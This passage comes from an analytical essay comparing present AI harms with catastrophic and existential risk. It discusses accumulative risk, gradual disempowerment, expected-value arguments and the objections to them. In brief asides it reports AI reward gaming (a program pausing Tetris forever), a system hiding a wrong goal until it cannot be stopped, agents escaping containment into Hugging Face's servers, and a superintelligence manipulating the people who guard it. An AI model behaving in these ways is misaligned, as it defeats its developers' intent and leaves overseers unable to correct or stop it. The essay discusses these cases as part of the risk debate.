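| Suicide and delusions | Signs of distress in conversations | Any estimate of the net effect |
| Bad medical or legal advice | Models' errors in tests | How many people act on the errors and are harmed |

Only driverless cars have good figures for how much harm they cause, how much they are used and what would have happened without them, largely because regulators require companies to report crashes and human drivers provide a ready comparison. Robodebt and the Dutch scandal are well documented only because courts and inquiries spent years on them.

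Chatbot companies already have much of what researchers would need. They know how many people use each version of a model, and they could introduce a new safeguard for a random half of users first, then compare how often the two groups showed signs of crisis in the following weeks. This would give a first measurement of whether a change in the chatbot makes vulnerable people better or worse off, though it would not count deaths, since a company usually does not learn that a user has died.

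## Whether everyday harms can build into a catastrophe

Adding up everyday harms can miss part of the damage, because a harm may also leave people less able to withstand the next one. Suppose rabbits overrun a town on a river. They eat $10,000 worth of vegetables a year, which comes to $200,000 over 20 years. They also burrow into the flood bank and lower it by 30 centimetres a year, but the $200,000 leaves this out because it costs the town nothing until the river rises.

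Suppose too that the bank starts out 7 metres high, and that the chance of a flood higher than x metres in any year is e^(−x). If nobody repairs the bank, the danger grows like this:

| Year | Height of the bank | Chance that the town floods that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 m | 0.09% |
| 5 | 5.8 m | 0.3% |
| 10 | 4.3 m | 1.4% |
| 15 | 2.8 m | 6% |
| 20 | 1.3 m | 27% |

The town has a 95% chance of staying dry for the first ten years, but if it does, it has only a 33% chance of staying dry for the next ten.

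Some everyday AI harms simply add up. Others may also do damage beyond their combined losses. A scam that imitates a daughter's voice costs the victim money, and enough of these scams could make people ignore genuine calls for help.

This kind of damage is hard to find by checking a chatbot's answers one at a time. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of someone who keeps asking whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each sympathetic reply might be acceptable on its own, while the series makes it harder for the person to consider other explanations. The paper does not assume that long use is harmful, and it mentions studies in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

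### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) applies this idea to the largest harms. A *decisive* risk is the risk of an abrupt event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The standard example is a superintelligence that aims to make as many paperclips as possible and kills people because they might switch it off. An *accumulative* risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

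Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complex system affect each other. A disturbance starts in one part and spreads to connected parts, as when the failure of one power station overloads others. It can grow if its effects feed back to where it began. Past some threshold, even a small further disturbance can change the whole system abruptly. She focuses on the economy, politics and the military, which are so closely connected that trouble in one can spread to the others.

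In her main scenario, set in 2040, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on what to do. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

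In Kasirzadeh's general account, a modest disturbance can bring down a weakened society. The scenario, however, involves a large simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, which would probably kill many people even in a healthy society. It is therefore more convincing about how everyday harms could worsen a catastrophe than about how they could cause one.

Kasirzadeh also hopes to reconcile people who worry about extinction with those who worry about present harms. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru were not as "existentially serious" as his own. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, this division is a mistake, because work against disinformation or mass surveillance also reduces existential risk. Kasirzadeh wants specialist bodies to track harms in each sector and share what they find, alongside central oversight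 of the most advanced AI.

This only partly reconciles the two camps. Kasirzadeh accepts that some social risks have no existential implications, and a lawyer has good reasons to help victims of sexual deepfakes even if deepfakes could never bring down civilisation. The camps could also agree that both paths exist but disagree about which is more likely. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative path is less plausible, but she doesn't estimate the probability of either.

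### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow path to existential catastrophe that requires neither a collapse nor an AI that seeks power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and because none of them can run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true, but it would no longer hold if AI could do nearly all the work better and more cheaply.

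For more than a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies make what ordinary people want largely because those people earn wages to spend. If AI did the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and companies would have less reason to produce things for them. A company that insisted on close human oversight would probably lose business to one that did not.

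Governments, too, have had practical reasons to educate their citizens and give them rights, because they needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Profits from AI could make governments less responsive in the same way. An automated security force might also obey an order to fire on a crowd, which human soldiers can refuse.

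Culture has had a similar safeguard, because beliefs that badly harmed the communities that held them tended to die out with those communities. If AI systems wrote and spread most of what people read and watched, a harmful ideology could keep spreading no matter how much it harmed people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another only moves the burden between them. For instance, if a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, citizens would depend on the state for money, but the state would no longer need their taxes. The companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

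In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say over the future. In the worse one, people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

### Why both expect quiet years

Neither hypothesis predicts an AI catastrophe in the first four years of widespread chatbot use. If Kasirzadeh's is right, we should expect more and more disruptions, with recovery taking longer each time. The hypothesis from Kulveit and colleagues is compatible with rising prosperity and little visible trouble, while people hand more and more decisions to AI because it makes them well.

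A clean record is therefore almost no evidence against either. In the town with the rabbits, the chance of four dry years is 99.4% if the bank is shrinking and 99.6% if it is sound, so the likelihood ratio is 1.002.

Slow weakening is also a problem for the argument that moderate disasters should come before huge ones. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, makes this point in a comment on an article by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who classify the ways humanity might survive powerful AI. Technical limits might stop anyone from building it, or people might ban it, perhaps after a frightening accident. If it is built, its goals might be compatible with our survival, or people might be able to control it reliably.

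Vredenburgh thinks this list works better for decisive risks than for accumulative ones. If the danger comes from using ordinary AI everywhere without proper safeguards, it could keep growing even if the technology stopped improving. There might also be no accident to provoke a ban. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks gradually reduced the cash they held in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules, and the system weakened until it could no longer withstand a shock.

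Vredenburgh doubts that caution would lead to a ban either, because people make decisions about AI one at a time. Suppose companies and governments make 1,000 separate decisions to use AI, and each adds a 0.01% chance of catastrophe. Each decision looks well worth the risk, but together they bring the chance to about 10%. A principle that forbids serious risks would therefore allow each decision on its own but forbid all of them taken together.

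### What would count against them

A hypothesis that is consistent with both a clean record and a catastrophe may be consistent with any outcome. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen objects similarly to claims of existential risk from AI in general. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument, such claims are speculation rather than science because they offer no testable hypotheses.

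But people can find out whether rabbits are destroying a flood bank before a flood comes, by measuring the bank's height. The weakness of the financial banks was measurable too. At the end of 2007 Lehman Brothers had about $31 of assets for every $1 of its own capital, so a fall of little more than 3% in the assets' value would have wiped out that capital. Since the crisis, central banks have used stress tests to calculate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop similar tests for the risks that AI poses to society.

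Measuring recovery would be the most useful way to test Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. If hospitals restored their services faster after each cyberattack, even as they used more AI, that would count against it. If similar attacks caused longer and wider disruption every year, that would support it. No single figure would be enough, because a system is always resilient to a particular threat, as *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) points out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested.

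Good performance with AI can also hide a loss of skill. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people adapt less well to change when AI explores new possibilities for them. Their ability to adapt declines towards zero if AI use stays above a critical level. Below that level, they can keep the ability if it hasn't already fallen too far. A hospital could check for this decline by having its radiologists read some scans without AI every year. If their unaided accuracy held up through a decade of heavy AI use, this worry would be much weaker, at least for radiology.

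Gradual disempowerment is harder to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of national income, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and the fraction of popular culture that it produces. These figures would measure how much people use AI, but not whether they were losing influence. For example, a company whose managers let AI choose suppliers may be serving its customers better than before. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between AI that helps people and AI that displaces them as an open question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice the loss of control until they have given up their authority.

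A more direct test is how governments treat people whose labour they don't need. Rentier states support the hypothesis, but retired people in democracies seem to count against it. Governments spend heavily on them although they no longer work, probably in part because they vote. This is not conclusive, since workers also vote for pensions they expect to receive one day. Much better evidence against the hypothesis would be several countries where labour's share of income fell from 60% to 30% and governments remained as responsive to ordinary voters as before. If responsiveness fell along with labour's share, Kulveit and colleagues would have a strong case.

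The largest empirical study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks at individuals. Two of the four researchers also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two were at Anthropic at the time. The study used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against his or her values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the severe problems, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

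Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated. Moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave the moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. This is some evidence that consumer choice won't correct the problem, since people may prefer an assistant that flatters them or makes decisions for them. But the study mostly measured the potential for harm in single conversations, so it can't show whether governments and companies will stop serving people once they no longer need them.

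### Would people repair the damage?

A town that noticed its flood bank shrinking would probably repair it, and even partial repairs would greatly reduce the risk of a flood. If the residents replaced 20 of the 30 centimetres lost each year, the bank would still be 5 metres high after 20 years, and the annual chance of a flood would be 0.7%. Without repairs, the bank would be 1 metre high and the chance would be 37%.

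Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both leave out most of this repair work. He argues that in both accounts feedback only makes things worse, and people watch passively as they lose control. History suggests they would resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on AI. Countries also differ, so a single worldwide decline is unlikely. The European Union, for example, may be better able than the United States to protect workers who lose their jobs.

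This is a strong objection to treating the decline as inevitable, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Jedlička himself expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments with AI surveillance and automated forces could suppress resistance. The machine-breakers mostly failed, even though employers still needed workers.

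In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that if people stop earning wages, income will go to the owners of capital, who are also people. He accepts that most of humanity could lose influence to a small elite. But he doubts that the elite would lose it too, unless their AI systems were misaligned, because truthful AI advisers could warn them in time. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

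One reply is that legal ownership doesn't guarantee control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. The example only partly supports Kulveit and colleagues, though, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which were obvious to everyone at the time.

Davidson also argues that much of the work can wait, because a gradual problem leaves time to respond with help from powerful AI. That is reasonable if people can recognise the problem while they still have the power to fix it. A town that puts off work on its flood bank needs to inspect the bank every year, because the lack of a flood so far doesn't show that the bank is sound.

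### From serious harm to permanent loss

The last step in both hypotheses, from serious damage to irreversible damage, has the least support. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people within a few years, and European society recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing Covid-19, which disrupted economies everywhere within months. But the pandemic is evidence only that disruption spreads quickly, since most economies were growing again the following year. Economies also recovered from the financial crisis, though slowly and painfully.

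Suppose AI has a 50% chance of seriously weakening society, a weakened society has a 10% chance of collapsing with mass deaths, and humanity has a 1% chance of never recovering from such a collapse. The chance of a catastrophe would then be 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe would be only 0.05%. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis about catastrophes in general, which is much easier to defend.

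Gradual disempowerment needs a different kind of permanence, since people might survive and even prosper. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out two conditions. People must lose meaningful influence over civilisation, and they must permanently lose any realistic means of regaining it. Depending on AI meets neither condition by itself. A country that uses AI to run its tax system depends on it heavily, but has not lost control if its parliament can still change the rules or replace the system.

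The word "existential" can also be applied too broadly. Vredenburgh would extend it to a future in which people survive and keep their autonomy but their lives are extremely bad, which seems fair if the misery is severe and lasting. Davidson points out that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be good for people, so a loss of influence need not be a disaster. If we called every harm that might contribute to a collapse existential, the term would cover most of what governments already worry about, from unemployment to fake news, and would no longer distinguish the dangers from which we could not recover.

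## The case for putting the worst outcomes first

Someone can doubt that everyday harms will build into a catastrophe and still think catastrophe deserves attention first. Step 6 of the argument from a clean record ranks certain, present harms above improbable ones. The usual reply is to multiply the size of each harm by its probability and compare the results.

Suppose everyday AI harms kill 10,000 people a year, and AI also has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10 million. The disaster then accounts for 10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000 expected deaths a year, as many as the everyday harms. If the disaster would kill a billion people, a yearly chance of one in 100,000 would be enough to match them. We cannot tell from four years without a disaster whether the actual risk is above or below these break-even points, because with chances this small, four years would almost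 certainly pass without one anyway.

Two problems with equal expected deaths are not necessarily equally good uses of money. Suppose $100 million could prevent 5% of the everyday deaths, or 500 a year. Spending it on preventing the disaster would save more lives on average only if it cut the annual risk by more than a twentieth, from 0.1% to below 0.095%. With good data, researchers might be able to confirm the 500 lives saved, but nobody could observe that drop in risk.

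The sum also counts only deaths, so it leaves out false debts and sexual deepfakes on one side and, on the other, the hunger and disorder that might follow 10 million deaths at once. And it gives 10 million deaths in a single year the same weight as 10,000 a year for a thousand years, although people would have centuries to reduce the slower toll.

The full argument for putting the worst outcomes first therefore needs more than size and probability:

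1. The worst AI outcomes would be enormous, up to the death of everyone.
2. Their probability is too high to ignore.
3. Some of them would be irreversible.
4. Few people work on preventing them, so extra effort still goes a long way.
5. That effort can actually lower the risk.

People who accept the conclusion disagree about what makes the losses so large, and some objections count against only one of their answers.

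### Counting future generations

Bostrom (2013) estimates in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that if humanity survives, and Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 more people could live. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom concludes that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should generally try to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. He calls this a rule of thumb, since there are other moral aims.

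He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is larger than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because only the second would end human history. With eight billion people alive, the last 1% is 80 million people, but their deaths would also prevent all future lives.

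Ord makes a similar case in *The Precipice* (2020). He had worked on global poverty and was slow to turn to the distant future because present suffering seemed more urgent. He came to think that future people may be less able to protect themselves than the poorest people today, since they have no say in the risks we take.

Bostrom's calculation works only if bringing a happy person into existence is worth about as much as saving one who already exists. Many people reject this, since someone who never exists does not miss anything. They would count the eight billion deaths in an extinction but not the 10^16 missing lives. Bostrom gives other reasons for avoiding extinction, such as a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. Those reasons may be good, but they aren't quantified, so they cannot show that reducing the risk by one in 100 million outweighs almost everything else.

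### Counting only people alive now

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates to derive a combined risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI of at least 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant.

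They then apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. Agencies value a life by what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their chance of dying by one in 10,000, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The calculation has four steps:

- A ten-year programme costing less than $400 billion lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.
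- Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine of the 330 million Americans, so the programme saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley base the most important figure, the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, on judgement rather than measurement. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit our present evidence, and they find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. The programme would break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points.

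Most of the money would go toward pandemics. Work on AI safety and governance would cost at most $10 billion, and on the same assumptions it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

Shulman and Thornley also think the argument from future generations would justify sacrifices that voters in a democracy would not accept. If 10^16 lives are at stake, it would have a government cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk. Cost-benefit analysis limits this spending because it is based on what citizens will pay for their own safety. It would still justify funding many of the measures that people concerned with the distant future want most.

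### When uncertainty dominates the sum

The economist Martin Weitzman studied a different problem, which is that we may not know enough about extreme losses to put a limit on them. He presented his result, the "dismal theorem", in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008).

Suppose a quantity varies from year to year along a bell curve around a known average. If we also know its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, the chance of a result five standard deviations below average is about one in 3.5 million. If we have to estimate the standard deviation from four years of data, the chance of a result five estimated standard deviations below average is about one in 270, because those four years may have been unusually calm. More data would reduce the difference but never remove it entirely.

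Weitzman combines this with risk aversion, the idea that losing a dollar hurts more the less you have left. Let C be future consumption, and suppose its logarithm follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In a standard model, the expected value of one extra unit of future consumption is proportional to

E[C^(−η)] = e^(−ημ + η²σ²/2),

where η measures risk aversion. If we know σ, this is an ordinary finite number. If we are unsure of σ, we have to average the formula over all its possible values. The formula grows exponentially with σ², while the probability of a large σ falls much more slowly, so the average is infinite. Taken literally, society should then give up almost everything it has to protect itself against the worst cases.

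Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, stresses that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. Capping the worst possible loss is one way to avoid the infinity, but Weitzman answers that the result then depends heavily on the cap. With a tail this heavy, most of the expected loss comes from the largest losses we choose to include.

The theorem is a good reason to distrust any calculation that leaves out the worst cases because nobody has observed them, especially when the record is as short as AI's. It does not show that AI is dangerous, and the harm to people alive now has a natural limit, since no disaster can kill more than everyone.

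### Why no past catastrophe is necessary

None of these arguments starts from how often catastrophes have happened. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that no event has ever killed five billion people, and rely instead on near misses, statistical models and trends in technology. For pandemics, they can fall back on the historical record, because outbreaks as bad as Covid-19 happen about once a century and preventing those would by itself justify the cost of the pandemic measures. They have no comparable record for AI.

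People who put the worst outcomes first offer a causal argument about AI. Developers train a system by rewarding the behaviour they want, but systems often find ways to earn the reward without doing what the developers intended. One program paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. A far more capable system might hide a wrong goal until people could no longer stop it. Shulman and Thornley also cite expert judgement, including a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control.

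Evidence can still count against this kind of argument. If developers found that more capable models gamed their rewards less and less, even when nobody was checking, the estimate of the risk should fall whether or not a catastrophe had ever happened.

Some disasters can't be reversed, which is a reason not to wait for the first one before acting. Airlines became safer partly because investigators studied each crash, but Bostrom points out that this approach fails when there is "no opportunity to learn from failure". Ord describes how close the world came to nuclear war in October 1962, when the captain of a Soviet submarine near Cuba ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's political officer agreed, which would have been enough to fire it on any of the three other submarines in the group. But this one also carried the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused.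 A government that waited for a nuclear war before taking the danger seriously might not have had a chance to correct its mistake.

This reasoning is weaker for smaller disasters. If AI killed 10 million people, the survivors could ban the systems responsible or redesign them. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to prioritize extinction and permanent loss of control, but a much weaker reason to prioritize catastrophes in general. It also isn't evidence of how likely any of these outcomes are.

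### Objections to the argument from future generations

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count in full, but disputes the arithmetic. Bostrom's reduction of one in 100 million applies to the total risk over a billion years, which makes it larger than it sounds. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million, whereas Ord puts this century's risk at one in six.

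Thorstad explores the consequences in a second paper, *High risk, low reward*. In its simplest model, humanity faces the same extinction risk r in every century, and each century it survives has value v. If we survive this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r.

Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f. Our chance of surviving the century rises by fr, so the gain is fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove, but also that humanity will probably not last long afterwards.

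This greatly lowers Bostrom's estimate. With a billion people alive at a time and a 20% risk in every century, surviving this century would secure about five billion expected lives instead of 10^16. Lowering this century's risk by one in 100 million would then save about 50 lives instead of 100 million.

Bostrom's conclusion can still hold if the present danger is temporary. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% a century now and falls later.

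| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The largest values require a short period of danger followed by very low risk. Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect this. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how that would reduce the risk a hundredfold or more. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI might itself end the danger by managing the other risks. People who expect that have a reason to put AI safety first that he has not rebutted.

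Thorstad's other criticism is about the size of future populations. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere. He cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. Nobody can confidently predict birth rates centuries ahead, but a future population of 10^16 is at least as speculative.

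These values are still large after the corrections. If about 10 billion people live in each century, a tenth of a century is worth a billion lives. Thorstad's models undermine the claim that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk outweighs everything else, but they leave a strong case for any measure that could remove a tenth of a serious risk.

Discounting also reduces the weight given to the distant future. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about 1/21,000 of a life today. Many philosophers think it is wrong to value people less merely because they will live later. A discount for the chance that humanity will have died out by then is easier to defend, but Thorstad's model already includes that chance.

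Another objection is that very large numbers can justify almost anything. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a quintillion lives. Even if you think the chance that he is telling the truth is only one in a quadrillion, giving him the wallet saves 1,000 lives in expectation, and he can always promise more. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this "Pascal's mugging". Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the willingness to give up any certain good for even a tiny chance of a large enough one. Bostrom acknowledges that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems. Yet in his most extreme example, which counts simulated minds, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more than a billion lives.

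The usual reply is that nobody needs such numbers, because the risk from AI may be 1% or more, and people insure their homes against less likely events. One person's chance of making the difference may still be minute, as it is for a voter in a national election, but a rule of ignoring tiny chances would lead groups to bad decisions. If 10,000 researchers could each lower the risk by one in a million, together they could lower it by one percentage point, yet none of them would try if they followed the rule. Fanaticism is a serious objection to arguments that need 10^16 lives to make up for a minute probability, but it has little force when the argument rests on a 1% risk and eight billion people.

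None of this weakens Shulman and Thornley's case much. Their argument does not depend on counting future people, their estimates of risk are far from tiny, and they already discount at 7%, which only halves the benefit over ten years.

### Objections that also apply to people alive now

Nobody has measured the probability of an AI catastrophe, and critics object that an expected loss calculated from an invented probability is also invented. Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates need not be accurate, since it is often enough to know that the risk exceeds some low value. We can test this with forecasts from people who doubt the danger. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.38% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, which averages about 0.05% per decade. If $10 billion of safety work removed a tenth of one decade's risk, the benefit to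 Americans on Shulman and Thornley's assumptions would be about $32 billion. If it removed only a hundredth, the benefit would be about $3 billion, less than the work cost.

People who agree about the danger can still disagree about how much to spend on safety work, depending on how much they think it achieves. We have very little evidence about its effect, because nobody can compare the number of catastrophes with and without it. Researchers can measure whether a safeguard reduces misbehaviour in tests, but they have to guess how much this lowers the chance of a disaster.

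Some safety work might even raise the risk. Thorstad notes that Ord and others oppose research on deflecting asteroids because the same technology could steer one towards Earth. Bostrom warns that governments could exploit fear of speculative dangers to justify aggression or restrict civil liberties. Suppose a $400 billion programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.02 points, worth about $130 billion, so the programme is a bad investment even though it will probably lower the risk.

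The premise about neglect can also go out of date. Bostrom explains that we should expect too little spending on safety because each country pays the full cost of its own efforts, while most of the benefit goes to others. Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, but that figure is several years old. Extra work achieves less as others do more. If two safeguards would each halve a 1% risk, the first to be adopted removes half a percentage point and the second removes a quarter of a point.

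Counting only people alive now can also favour taking risks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will die without a great medical advance, and superintelligence might provide one. Suppose a woman has 40 years left and would live another 1,000 if superintelligence went well. Building it would raise her life expectancy even if it had a 95% chance of killing her at once. Bostrom's more detailed models account for factors such as safety progress and the declining value of extra years, and he still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

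In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. A person may reasonably refuse a gamble that would probably kill her, and those who want to take it would also be gambling with the lives of those who don't. But Bostrom's argument does expose a gap in the case based on the interests of people alive today. That case supports spending money to make AI safer, since a lower risk is better for them whenever AI is developed. Whether it also supports delay depends on how much safer each year of waiting would make AI, and on how many people would die in that year whom AI could have saved.

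## The case for putting present harms first

Most people who would put AI's present harms first do not get there by comparing expected deaths. They rely on four other arguments:

- present harms are known, while catastrophe is conjecture;
- people can act on present harms and check the results;
- present harms fall on identifiable people, often people with little power;
- talk of catastrophe draws attention away from those harms and serves AI companies.

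Critics of the AI industry often make several of these arguments together, but different facts would count against each.

### Known harms and conjectured ones

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna firmly defend the first argument. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they say the real threat of AI is harms such as wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care, rather than its "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) repeats a claim from Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* that the evidence for the doomsday scenarios is thin or even nonexistent. In BBC's *Prava pretnja je nesmotrena upotreba veštačke inteligencije, a ne sama AI* (2026), Meredith Whittaker, who runs the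 foundation behind the messaging app Signal, similarly says that the risk from AI is very real, but that fear of AI turning against humanity has no scientific basis.

We can be certain that a harm exists without knowing how large it is. Nobody doubts that some people have talked to chatbots before killing themselves, but whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent is also conjecture at present. So the certainty that present harms exist is not a reason to rank them above a catastrophe unless the probability of the catastrophe is negligible.

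Bender and Hanna consider the risk of extinction negligible because they think language models cannot reason. They compare the models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions. This view has become harder to defend now that AI systems have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Bender and colleagues also recommend an article disputing that OpenAI's models "escaped containment" in July 2026. But the agents entered Hugging Face's servers, and whether they understood what they were doing made little difference to the company. None of this makes extinction likely, but it removes one reason for ruling it out.

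### Harms that people can act on

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) recommends work on "the things we can study, understand and control", such as existing AI systems and their immediate successors. An advantage of this work is that its effects can be measured. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If a new safeguard would cut that share by a tenth, the company could give it to a million users, withhold it from another million, and have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a week.

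Now suppose safety work cuts the annual chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, from 0.1% to 0.09%. To have the same chance of detecting that reduction by counting catastrophes, we would need to observe about 1.5 million years with the safety work and 1.5 million without it.

People who work on catastrophic risk have to rely on indirect measurements, such as how often a model tries to leave a test environment, so a funder who wants to know what her money achieved has a sound reason to put present harms first. This reason is weaker for a government, which also has to prepare for dangers it can't measure well.

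Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* goes further and argues that work on present problems would also deal with much of the larger danger. A rogue AI would have to pass several checkpoints at which people could stop it. For instance, it would depend on people for electricity and computer chips until the economy was fully automated. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) doubts that checkpoints would work after someone has built a superintelligence, because it might manipulate the people guarding them. The earlier checkpoints are more promising, but people have to recognise them in time.

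### Who gets hurt

In an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Whittaker says that AI already threatens or harms low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people, among others. Her main argument is that waiting for a threat that also reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that the harms to everyone else don't matter until then. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related criticism of wealthy countries that treat existential risk as the most important kind, and asks whose livelihoods they have in mind.

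This argument works well against anyone who thinks AI deserves regulation only if it might kill everybody. It works less well against someone who thinks a catastrophe is fairly likely, because most of the people it killed would not be privileged either. Suppose everyday AI harms and a possible disaster each account for 10,000 expected deaths a year, and we give three times as much weight to the death of a disadvantaged person. The weighted total is 30,000 for everyday harms if all their victims are disadvantaged, and 20,000 for the disaster if half its victims are. The extra weight then favours present harms by 1.5 to 1 rather than 3 to 1.

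Some obligations hold however we weigh present harms against future ones. The Australian government wrongly took money from the victims of Robodebt, so it owes them repayment whatever the chance of human extinction. A company whose chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself cannot excuse this by pointing to its spending on controlling superintelligence. Such obligations seem to be the strongest part of the case for putting present harms first. They require governments and companies to stop wronging people and to compensate those they have wronged, but they don't settle how to divide the rest of their money and time.

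### The distraction argument, premise by premise

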